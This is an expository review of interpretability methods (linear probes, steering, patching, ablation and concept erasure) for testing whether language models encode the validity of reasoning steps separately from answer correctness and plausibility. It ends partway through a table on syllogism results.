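# Whether language models represent the validity, content and correctness of reasoning steps separately

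## Three properties of a reasoning step and how activations are read

Large language models produce text one token (word fragment) at a time, predicting each token from everything before it. Given a mathematics problem, a model usually writes out its working before the answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. One complete chain, from the problem to the final answer, is a *trace*, and each sentence, line or operation in it is a *step*. The boundaries between steps are a matter of convention. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) treats each sentence as a step, while *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) cuts long traces at blank lines and merges the pieces until each is at least 400 tokens long.

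A reasoning step's *validity* is whether it follows from the problem and the earlier steps. Its *content* is its subject matter, its numbers and the operation it performs. The step also belongs to a trace, whose *answer correctness* is whether its final answer is right. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, from which researchers can extract a good deal of information. It is an open question whether activations represent these three properties separately, or whether an apparent signal for validity is really a signal for a right answer or familiar subject matter.

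The question matters because researchers already build monitors on activations. MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, describes one called ReProbe, a plug-in module that reads a model's internal states and outputs the probability that the current reasoning step is correct. If that output only predicts whether the final answer will be right, the tool would pass flawed steps whenever the answer looked likely to be correct, and a vendor could still sell it as a check on reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) names debugging, education and tool-using agents as settings where one wrong intermediate step can do damage even if the final answer is right. It is also unclear whether a model would represent validity at all. Training that rewards only final answers puts no direct pressure on it to do so, since a trace with flawed working and a right answer gets the full reward.

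### One problem, three traces

A model is asked how many eggs are left if it starts with 3 boxes of 12 eggs and 6 eggs break. The answer is 30. Here are three ways the model might write out the solution.

| Trace | First step | Second step | Does the second step follow from the first? | Is the answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 × 12 = 36 | 36 − 6 = 30 | yes | yes |
| Carried error | 3 × 12 = 38 | 38 − 6 = 32 | yes | no |
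| Lucky | 3 × 12 = 38 | 38 − 6 = 30 | no | yes |

Validity is a property of a step in its context, whereas answer correctness is a property of the whole trace. In the carried-error trace, the subtraction is valid but the answer is wrong. In the lucky trace, neither step is valid, but the two mistakes cancel, so both steps count as part of a "correct" solution. Content varies separately from both properties. If the boxes held light bulbs instead of eggs, the content would change but every entry in the table would stay the same. The sentence "so 30 are left" has the same content wherever it appears, but it follows from 36 and not from 38.

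The second step of the carried-error trace hides a further distinction. Given 38 eggs, taking away 6 leaves 32, so the step is valid. But there were never 38 eggs. Judged against the true state of the problem, which is 36 eggs before any break, the step is wrong. This second standard is *gold-state validity*: whether a step is right given the true state, ignoring errors made earlier in the trace. *Outcome Is Not Verification*, an anonymous manuscript under review at a machine-learning journal, writes it as

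$$y_t(r_t, w) = \mathbf{1}\{\, r_t \text{ is correct relative to } s^*_{t-1}(w) \text{ and the slot semantics} \,\}$$

Here *w* is the problem, *r*ₜ is the step at position *t*, and *s*\* is the state that a faultless calculation would have reached just before that step. The "slot semantics" are what the step is supposed to do, here subtracting the broken eggs. The label is 1 if the step is right and 0 if it is wrong, so "38 − 6 = 32" gets a 0. The label for the lucky trace depends on whether the annotator checks the result or the whole line, because the result, 30, matches the true state but the line subtracts from a wrong number.

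The "step correctness" labels in many datasets often mix the two standards. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) notes that human step labels long had no formal definition in the literature. After the first mistake, a solver can follow a correct process to wrong numbers or a wrong process to correct ones. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) concludes that correctness has no clear definition after that mistake.

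One common response is to label steps only up to the first error. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) did this in PRM800K, a released set of 800,000 human judgements on the steps of model-written solutions. This reduced the labelling work and simplified the comparison with training on final answers alone. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) likewise asks only for the earliest error. Neither scheme would label "38 − 6 = 32" in the egg example. *ProcessBench* justifies its choice with almost the same case, in which a solution computes x = 2 where x should be 3. Later lines may then obey the rules of algebra but still use the wrong x, which makes their correctness "ambiguous or debatable".

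Other datasets do label steps after the first error, but their rules differ. *AutoPRM* (2024) marks every step after the first significant error as incorrect. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) marks a step as incorrect if it builds on an earlier error, but marks a later step as correct if it repairs the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach. In *BioPRM* (2026), which covers laboratory protocols, an earlier error does not automatically make the unchanged steps after it incorrect. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) may accept a step that only restates the faulty situation, but rejects one that uses the error to advance the argument. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) calls the correctness of single steps after an error "ill-defined" and instead labels *prefixes*, which consist of the problem and all steps up to some point. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix is also labeled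 incorrect.

Perhaps the most useful treatment is to give the case its own name, as *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta et al., 2025) does. The paper first identifies the earlier steps that each step depends on. It then calls a step a *native error* if the fault lies in the step itself, and an *accumulation error* if the step is logically valid but at least one of its premises is wrong. For example, "3 × 12 = 38" is a native error and "38 − 6 = 32" is an accumulation error.

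These choices affect any experiment that looks for validity inside a model. A classifier trained on labels that turn negative at the first error and stay negative could do well by detecting that the trace so far contains an error, without any information about whether the present step follows from the one before. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) find that the terminology for judging reasoning steps is highly unstandardised. In the work they review, "validity" in tasks about facts and common sense tends to mean that earlier steps entail the step, or at least do not contradict it, while in mathematics it tends to mean that the calculation is accurate.

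### Plausibility and recoverability

*Plausibility* is the aspect of content that concerns agreement with what is true in the world. An argument can be valid without being plausible, or plausible without being valid. "Everything that lays eggs is a bird; crocodiles lay eggs; so crocodiles are birds" is a valid argument with a false conclusion. "All birds lay eggs; hens lay eggs; so hens are birds" has a true conclusion but is invalid, because the same pattern would also lead to the conclusion that crocodiles are birds.

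Plausibility also differs from how likely the text is. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, point out that the country a language model rates most probable after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, even though this makes the sentence false.

*Recoverability* is how likely the model is to reach the right answer if it continues from a given point in a trace. Researchers estimate it by brute force. They cut the trace at that point, let the model finish it many times with some randomness in the choice of words, and count the successes. Subhnil and colleagues define the true probability and its estimate, in effect, as

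$$V_t = \Pr(\text{right final answer, given } s_t), \qquad \hat{p}_t = \frac{c_t}{K}$$

where *s*ₜ is the prefix, *K* is the number of sampled continuations, or rollouts, and *c*ₜ is how many of them end in the right answer. Imagine giving a model the egg problem and the line "3 × 12 = 38", and sampling 8 continuations. If 5 of them correct the slip and arrive at 30, the estimate is 5/8, or 0.625. The step is invalid and the trace is still quite recoverable. The opposite also happens. A step may be perfectly valid and lead nowhere, or the rest of the problem may be too hard for the model. Recoverability thus depends on who is continuing: a stronger model can rescue a prefix that a weaker one cannot.

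This quantity is also often called step correctness. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the prevailing automatic method, which counts all the steps so far as correct if at least one sampled continuation reaches the right answer. Under that rule, "3 × 12 = 38" would count as a correct step. Subhnil and colleagues, who call the quantity recoverability, require a success rate above 0.1, so one success in 16 attempts does not make a prefix recoverable.

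### Tokens, layers and activations

Modern language models use an architecture called the transformer. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which becomes "un", "h" and "appiness". The model then converts each token into a vector, an ordered list of usually a few thousand numbers.

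These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a second operation transforms each vector on its own. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of the word "bat", whose vector may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appeared earlier in the text. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The model then adds one of these tokens to the end of the text and repeats the process.

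An *activation*, or hidden state, is the vector at one layer for one token. A model with 36 layers that processes a trace of 500 tokens produces 18,000 of these vectors, so every experiment must choose which ones to read. The choice matters because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The activation at the equals sign in "38 − 6 =" may well contain the model's prediction of the answer, but only activations at later tokens, such as the one at the end of the line, can depend on whether the trace gives 32 or 30. Marks and Tegmark mostly read the activation at the punctuation mark that closes a statement, because they hypothesize that information about the whole statement collects there. *Outcome Is Not Verification* instead averages activations over the last four layers and all the tokens of a step.

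Researchers often feed a model a prepared reasoning trace that it did not write, including wrong steps it might never have produced, and record the activations as it processes each token. This is called teacher forcing. It gives researchers tight control over the wording, but the results may not carry over to text the model generates freely.

### Probes, directions and AUROC

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a label from an activation. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the idea as a way of studying what the separate layers of a neural network contribute. The usual version is logistic regression:

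$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The probe multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a weight from the list *w*, adds up the products, and adds a constant *b*. The function σ converts the total into a number *p* between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that the label is, say, "valid". With a toy activation of two numbers, *h* = (2, 1), weights *w* = (1.5, −1) and *b* = −0.5, the total is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and *p* is about 0.82. To train the probe, researchers collect activations with known labels and adjust *w* and *b* until the predictions fit the labels, leaving the language model unchanged. They then test the probe on examples not used in training.

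Each activation can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The probe divides that space with a flat boundary, and its weights, *w*, form an arrow perpendicular to the boundary. A *direction* is an arrow along which a property is thought to vary, so the further a point lies along it, the more strongly the property is present.

There is an even simpler way to get a direction. Average the activations of all the valid examples, average those of all the invalid ones, and subtract:

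$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

This *difference-in-means* direction needs no training. Marks and Tegmark argue that it can be a better guess than the logistic regression direction at how a model represents a property. Suppose that activations carry validity along one direction and the size of the numbers along another, and that the two are not at right angles. Number size then adds noise to readings along the validity direction, and logistic regression tilts away from that direction to reduce the noise. The tilt improves classification but makes the result a worse estimate of the validity direction. The difference in means has no such tilt if number size varies independently of the labels. If the valid examples tend to have larger numbers, the difference in means also reflects number size, which is one form of the problem of correlated labels.

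Researchers often grade a probe by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose two valid steps score 0.9 and 0.6 and two invalid steps score 0.7 and 0.2. The valid step scores higher in three of the four valid–invalid pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the scores carry information but in reverse order. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it needs no cutoff between "valid" and "invalid", and a probe whose probabilities are all far too high can still have an AUROC of 1.

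### Steering, patching and ablation

An accurate probe shows that a simple formula can extract a label from the activations, but not whether the model uses that information. To test this, researchers change the activations and observe the output.

*Steering* adds a direction to an activation, or subtracts it, while the model is running:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

where *d* is the direction and α sets the strength and the sign. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) applies this to a model that checks solutions step by step, with a blank line before its comment on each step. The intervention adds a "strict" or a "lenient" direction at that blank line, before the model has written a word of the comment. What steering changes here is the *verdict*, the judgement a model gives when asked whether an argument or solution is valid, and the verdict may differ from the true label. If a direction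 makes the model reject valid and invalid steps alike more often, it governs the readiness to reject and has little to do with validity.

*Patching* replaces activations from one input with those from another. For example, a researcher could pair the egg problem with a twin that has 10 eggs to a box, whose correct answer is 24. The researcher runs the model on the original and saves its activations, then runs it on the twin but overwrites the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one. If the answer shifts from 24 towards 30, that activation carried the number of eggs per box, or something computed from it. Repeating this over all layers and tokens gives a map of where the information is. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the map only covers what differs between the two inputs. Both versions of the egg problem require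 the same subtraction, so this experiment could not locate the part of the model that subtracts.

The direction of the swap also matters. An input on which the model behaves as intended is called "clean", and its altered version is called "corrupted". Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the clean ones were *necessary*. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy circuit that the two tests can disagree. If an output needs both component A and component B, restoring A alone does not restore the output, but breaking A alone ruins it. If either component is enough, restoring A restores the output, but breaking A has no visible effect.

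*Ablation* removes information without putting in that of another input. The crude form overwrites an activation with zeros, or with its average over a dataset. A more selective form takes out a single direction and leaves the rest of the vector alone:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\, d$$

with *d* scaled to length 1. The product *h* · *d* measures how far the activation extends along the direction, and the formula subtracts exactly that much. For *h* = (2, 1) and *d* = (1, 0) the result is (0, 1). Doing the same for several directions at right angles to one another removes a whole *subspace*. If the model can then no longer tell valid steps from invalid ones, but does other tasks as well as before, it probably needed what was there.

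Ablation can make a component seem more or less important than it is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' outputs, comes with a warning that patching, especially zero ablation, can create activations that don't occur in normal use. A model may then fail because these activations are unusual, regardless of what information was removed. A model may also still perform well even if it normally relies on the ablated component, because, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, other components sometimes compensate for the loss.

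## What would show that the properties are encoded separately

Probes, steering, patching and ablation support claims of different strength, and "the model encodes validity separately" could mean any of three things. The weakest claim, *separate decodability*, is that a probe can distinguish valid steps from invalid ones when their answer correctness is the same and their content is similar, and can likewise decode each of the other two properties when the remaining ones are matched. A stronger claim, *separate directions*, is that validity varies along a different direction, or in a different subspace, from answer correctness and content. The strongest, *selective control*, is that changing the activations along the validity direction changes behaviour tied to validity, such as the model's verdict on a step, without changing its final answers or subject matter.

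Validity and answer correctness can each be decoded with the other held fixed even if the model encodes both along a single direction. Let *v* be +1 for a valid step and −1 for an invalid one, and let *c* be +1 if the trace reaches the right answer and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the activations contain only one relevant number, 2*v* + *c*. It equals 3 for valid steps with a right answer, 1 for valid steps with a wrong answer, −1 for invalid steps with a right answer and −3 for invalid steps with a wrong one. Valid steps always score higher than invalid ones among right-answer traces (3 against −1) and among wrong-answer traces (1 against −3). Right answers likewise always score higher than wrong ones among valid steps (3 against 1) and among invalid steps (−1 against −3). Yet the single direction might represent only how well the solution is going overall.

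Finding separate directions for two properties does not show that one can be changed without the other either. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and topic. They then used sparse autoencoders, which re-express an activation as a longer list of numbers called features, most of them zero. In two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, most features tracked only one concept. The features also did not interact, since steering two at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Even so, steering the feature that best tracked one concept often shifted several others.

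Mueller and colleagues' selectivity score divides the effect on the intended concept by the total effect on all the values of the other concepts. Average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, so the combined side effects were larger than the intended effect. Each side effect could still be small, since the total covers seven to nine other values. Earlier work they cite suggests a possible explanation, which is that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly not the ones that control it in the output. The concepts here were much simpler than validity, but an experiment on reasoning that stops after finding two directions would also leave untested whether changing one property changes the other.

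### A validity probe that reads only the answer

Imagine a dataset of 1,000 steps in which valid steps usually come from traces with right answers:

| | Right final answer | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid step | 450 | 50 |
| Invalid step | 50 | 450 |

Suppose the activations encode answer correctness but not validity. A probe trained on the validity labels will learn to label every step in a right-answer trace valid and every other step invalid. It will label 900 of the 1,000 steps correctly, or 90%.

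The overall AUROC is just as flattering. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give a formula for how well one two-valued label ranks examples by another:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{|\beta|}{2}$$

Here β is the share of valid steps that have a right answer minus the share of invalid steps that do. That is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the AUROC is 0.9. The paper is about image models, but the formula applies to any pair of two-valued labels. If a probe on this dataset scores above 0.9, the activations must contain something about validity beyond answer correctness. A score of 0.9 or less doesn't settle whether they do.

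Computing AUROC separately for right-answer and wrong-answer steps exposes the answer-only probe. The probe gives all 500 steps in a group the same score, so every comparison is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5 in both groups. Accuracy within each group would not reveal the problem. For example, the probe labels every right-answer step valid and scores 90%, because 450 of the 500 are valid. It misclassifies all 100 steps in the two mixed cells.

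The overall AUROC hides this because few of its comparisons are within a group. The 500 valid and 500 invalid steps form 250,000 pairs, but only 45,000 of these (18%) contain two steps with the same answer correctness, so a real but modest validity signal would barely change the overall AUROC.

### Independent features with almost the same direction

Correlated labels cause a similar problem for comparisons of directions. Suppose that a model really does encode validity and answer correctness independently:

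$$h = v\,a + c\,b$$

The vectors *a* and *b* have length 1 and are at right angles. Let the labels *v* and *c* each be +1 half the time and −1 the other half, so their correlation ρ is the average of their product. In the 1,000-step dataset, the labels agree 90% of the time, so ρ = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

Every valid step has *v* = 1, and the average *c* among valid steps is ρ, so their mean activation is *a* + ρ*b*. For invalid steps it is −*a* − ρ*b*. The same calculation works for answer correctness, and the two difference-in-means directions are

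$$\theta_v = 2(a + \rho b), \qquad \theta_c = 2(\rho a + b)$$

Their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, is the dot product divided by the two lengths:

$$\cos(\theta_v, \theta_c) = \frac{\rho + \rho}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}\,\sqrt{1+\rho^2}} = \frac{2\rho}{1+\rho^2}$$

With ρ = 0.8 the cosine is 1.6/1.64, or about 0.976, so the estimated directions are 13° apart even though the true ones are 90° apart. At ρ = 0.5 the cosine is still 0.8. A high cosine is therefore weak evidence that a model merges two properties, and this applies to the validity and plausibility directions in experiments on syllogisms.

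*Molecules Meet Language* (2026) found a similar effect in a chemistry model, where the direction for molecular weight was strongly aligned with the direction for the length of the molecule's written code. The cosines between directions like these shrank towards zero once the analysis removed the part of each property that such simple statistics could predict, although some alignment remained.

A trained probe may have the same problem. If readings along *a* are noisy, the probe can predict validity better by also using *b*, because *c* agrees with *v* 90% of the time.

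The four kinds of step have means *a* + *b*, *a* − *b*, −*a* + *b* and −*a* − *b*, so subtracting the invalid mean from the valid mean gives 2*a* within both the right-answer and the wrong-answer group, whatever the value of ρ. Averaging the two differences recovers the validity direction, but the result depends heavily on the mixed cells, and an estimate from 50 examples is noisy.

A low cosine can also mislead, because two directions can be far apart and still have the same effect. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used three methods to look for a direction that makes a model decline a question instead of inventing an answer. In Qwen3-1.7B the three directions were 50–81° apart, but pushing the activations along any of them turned most invented answers into the opening words of a refusal.

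### When the model's verdict agrees with the truth

Besides answer correctness, a validity probe could mistakenly pick up the model's own judgment of whether a step is valid. Suppose a model correctly judges 90% of valid steps and 90% of invalid ones. The 1,000-step table would have the same numbers if its columns were relabeled "judged valid" and "judged invalid". A probe trained on the true labels could therefore reach 90% accuracy by reading the model's judgment. If the model is right about every training example, the two labels are identical, and the training data do not determine which one the probe reads. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) uses the term "perfect aliasing" for labels that always agree. This is a serious defect in a monitor, because a probe that reads the model's judgment will fail when the model is confidently wrong.

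*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested this for final answers. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors, then judged in a separate turn whether their answers were correct. Lu recorded the activations at the last token of each answer, before the model saw the request for a judgement.

Right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed can show whether a direction tracks correctness or the model's verdict. A correctness direction should score the rejected right answers higher, while a verdict direction should score the endorsed wrong answers higher. Lu first computed the difference-in-means direction from the correctness labels alone and tested it on the other subject. In all eight tests, the direction tended to score endorsed wrong answers above rejected right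 ones, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874, so on these cases it followed the verdict rather than correctness.

Lu then applied the within-group repair described above to get one direction for self-judgement and another for correctness. Across subjects, the self-judgement direction predicted the verdict with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928, but the correctness direction predicted correctness with AUROCs of only 0.167 to 0.441. Correctness and verdict are exact opposites in these cases, so scores below 0.5 mean that even the repaired direction tended to follow the verdict. The correctness direction did no better on new questions from the same subject, where seven of eight scores were below 0.5.

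This need not contradict the algebra, which assumed directions at right angles. If the true directions overlap and the verdict signal is stronger, readings along the correctness direction will still follow the verdict. The within-group repair gives a better estimate of a direction, but it can't guarantee that readings along that direction are free of other signals. Lu's result concerns answers rather than steps, and it covers only confident judgements on questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. It is still a strong reason to ask for results on the disagreement cases before accepting that a probe detects validity.

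Another way to avoid the problem is to test a model whose verdict never varies. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested a 0.6-billion-parameter model that answered "yes" on all 1,200 trials of a verification task, although the correct answer was "no" on half of them. The model's accuracy was therefore 50%, while a probe on its activations had an AUROC of 0.964. The constant answer cannot explain that score, but the model's probability of answering "yes" may well have varied between trials.

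### Ruling out other explanations

The most direct remedy for correlated labels is a *crossed design*, which has enough examples of every combination of the properties. With 250 steps in each cell of the table, the answer-only probe would score 50%. Kazei used this approach for factual questions. Many test sets combine easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training data ends, so the labels "the model is right" and "the fact is old" nearly coincide. Kazei added 153 questions about obscure older facts, and Qwen3-1.7B failed on about two thirds of them.

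Perfect balance may be unnecessary. In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, probes identified concepts about equally well until the correlation in the training data passed 0.5, and then got worse. A bigger limitation is that crossing excludes only the properties that researchers thought to cross. The mixed cells are also unusual, since a valid step from a trace with a wrong answer usually comes with an error elsewhere, and a probe may respond to that error.

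*Testing on held-out forms and wordings* rules out the possibility that the probe has only learned phrases or templates that happen to accompany valid steps. Researchers train the probe on some argument forms and test it on others. The strictest version keeps the words the same. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* includes 73 false statements made of almost the same words as the true ones, mostly in a different order, and the probe still separated them with an AUROC of 0.897. But success on new forms doesn't show which property the probe detects. Lu's self-judgement direction transferred well between mathematics and films, so a probe that detects the model's own verdict could easily pass this test.

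A *control task* checks whether a probe's accuracy could come from its own learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that predict parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They gave each word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can only learn these labels by memorising each word's label. They define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one.

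A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26 points. A small neural network, which is a more flexible probe, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so it could have memorised most of its answers. The best layer can also depend on whether probes are compared by accuracy or by selectivity. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points, compared with 26 on the first).

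In a chain of thought, a probe is more likely to rely on position than on individual words, because some positions have higher success rates than others. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) therefore shuffles the success labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but randomizes which questions are labeled as successes. Probes trained on the real labels beat probes trained on the shuffled labels by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

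Researchers disagree about how to interpret control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's version gives a word the same label in every sentence, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. The task therefore rewards only memorisation and doesn't resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell sharply when the language model had random weights, so the score depends on the activations as well as the probe. For validity, control tasks have a more basic limit, because they detect memorisation but not reliance on a correlated property. The answer-only probe in the 1,000-step example would have high selectivity, because it learns a real pattern and would fail on random labels.

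*Text-only baselines* measure how well a classifier does without the activations. Kazei compared each probe with the strongest of four classifiers that used simple features of the question, such as its words, length and topic. In Qwen3-1.7B, the activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points, which is within the variation between test splits. They improved predictions of whether the model would refuse or invent an answer by 7.4 points. Without the baseline, both probes would have looked successful. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, the AUROC was 0.962 for the full probe and 0.817 for the candidate statement alone, so a good part of the score could be achieved without the premises.

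Beating a stronger baseline rules out more explanations for a probe's accuracy. If the probe beats a baseline that uses only word counts, those surface cues alone can't explain its accuracy. A large language model given the same text can determine whether a step is valid. If it matches the probe, the probe is no better than a careful reading of the text, but the activations may still represent validity.

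*Comparisons within one problem* control for difficulty, topic and anything else that stays the same across attempts. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied a model that runs its layers several times for each token. A probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted whether the answer would be right, but it could have been detecting difficulty, since hard problems produce more wrong answers. On a second set of questions, a baseline that included simple facts about the question did about as well. Kirin then compared right and wrong attempts at the same question, and the probe scored the right attempt higher in 74% of 73 pairs. Difficulty cannot explain this result, but differences in wording or timing between the attempts might. The process-verification score is based on the complementary design, which keeps the step's wording and changes the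 problem around it.

### Erasing a property

Concept erasure tests how a model behaves when a property can no longer be read from its activations. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until they did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then ran the rest of the model on the edited activations and measured how its predictions changed.

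The model was BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. A probe could identify the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing the most common label, but erasing that information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Erasing information about broad parts of speech reduced it from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing the same number of random directions only reduced it to 89.7%, so the larger drop was not just a result of deleting part of the vector. BERT apparently did not use the information about phrase starts at that point in the network, though Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier layer may have.

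Erasing one property also removes whatever correlates with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased labels back to the model as an extra input and retrained the later layers. This restored performance for parts of speech but not fully for grammatical relations between words, which suggests that erasing the relations had also removed other information.

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated removal with a single formula. It proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. The formula makes those averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. A nonlinear classifier may still recover the property, because the proof covers only linear ones.

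Applied to the earlier model *h* = *va* + *cb* with ρ = 0.8, erasing answer correctness by this method leaves

$$h' = (v - 0.8c)\,a$$

Valid steps now have the value 0.2 if the answer is right and 1.8 if it is wrong, and invalid steps have −1.8 and −0.2 respectively. Right-answer steps average 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (−1.8) = 0, and so do wrong-answer steps, so a linear probe trained on the whole dataset finds no signal for answer correctness. Among the valid steps alone, the value still separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The erasure also weakens the validity signal. The two large cells, which contain 900 steps, were 2 units apart along *a* and are now 0.4 apart, so in noisy activations validity would look much less decodable than it was before the erasure.

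He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when two labels are associated. Any erasure that linearly hides one label both overall and within each group of the other also destroys the linear signal for that other label. In four image models, information survived within groups after LEACE. Their alternative equalises the averages within each group separately. In the toy model this leaves a vector that depends only on *v*, so the method is a better test of whether validity is still readable after answer correctness is removed.

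### What interventions leave open

If researchers remove a validity direction and the model behaves as before, they may have failed to remove the information. Jiang (2026) gives a minimal example in *Refit the Probe*. Suppose an activation stores a property *y* twice, as *h* = (*y*, *y*), and the probe uses the first number. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, *y*). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read *y* from the second number, and so can the rest of the model if it uses that copy.

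Jiang found the same pattern in models trained on simple symbol-tracking tasks. After Jiang ablated a single direction, newly trained probes recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. When one pretrained model had to track whether a running count was odd or even, ablating the probe's direction reduced the model's accuracy by only 0.02%. But the model needed the information, because it lost almost all of its accuracy after Jiang removed directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing. An ablation that barely affects a model's accuracy is therefore informative only if a newly trained probe also fails.

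Failed steering is also inconclusive. Kirin tried to improve a model's answers by steering along directions from probes. None of the attempts worked, but Kirin limits the conclusion to the methods, strengths and sample sizes tested.

Successful interventions can also mislead, because the output may change for a reason other than the one being tested. In the simplest case, the estimated validity direction is *a* + 0.8*b*, as in the cosine calculation, and adding it moves the activation 80% as far towards "right answer" as towards "valid". If the model then accepts more steps, either shift could be the cause.

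An intervention can also activate a pathway that is normally idle, a result that Jiang attributes to Makelov and colleagues (2024). For example, an activation might consist of two numbers. The first is 1 for valid steps and −1 for invalid ones, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0 in normal use, but later layers would react strongly if it changed. Patching from an invalid step into a valid one along the diagonal direction (1, 1) changes the activation from (1, 0) to (0, −1), which never occurs in normal use. The output changes because the second number has changed, but it looks as if the model had been using validity.

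In Kazei's refusal experiment, pushing the activations of Qwen3-1.7B could make the model start a refusal every time, but only about a third of those openings led to actual refusals. When Kazei left the activations alone and forced the model to begin with the same words, the refusal rate was again about a third, so the push seems to have worked mainly by changing the opening words.

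## Syllogisms with believable and unbelievable conclusions

People often judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. The psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard studied this *belief bias* in 1983 with syllogisms, which are arguments that draw a conclusion about categories from two premises. People often accept a syllogism whose conclusion is believable but doesn't follow from the premises. The most influential explanation, dual-process theory, distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slower, deliberate analysis and attributes such errors to fast thinking.

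*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) compared models with people on syllogisms, on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and on the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Like people, the models answered more accurately when the content supported the logic. But we can't tell from the answers alone whether a model has separate signals for validity and plausibility and weighs them badly, or has a single signal for both.

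*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) argues that models represent validity and plausibility along similar directions in their activations, and that this similarity explains their bias toward judging plausible conclusions valid. The directions it reports are similar, but the way they were computed could account for part of the similarity, and a general signal for accepting a claim could account for much of the rest.

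### Measuring the content effect

The premises of a syllogism can combine in 64 ways, depending on the order of the terms and on whether each premise has the form "all", "no", "some" or "some … not". Of these, 27 have at least one valid conclusion. Bertolazzi and colleagues filled in every combination with ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines, once with a true conclusion and once with a false one. This gave 1,280 arguments, about 42% of them valid.

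They kept 30% of the arguments for testing and asked ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters whether each one was valid. In the *zero-shot* condition the model had to reply with one word, and in the chain-of-thought condition it reasoned first. These are the zero-shot results for Qwen2.5-32B:

| Argument | Example | Correct verdicts | "Valid" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | 100% | 100% |
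| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. | 60.92% | 60.92% |
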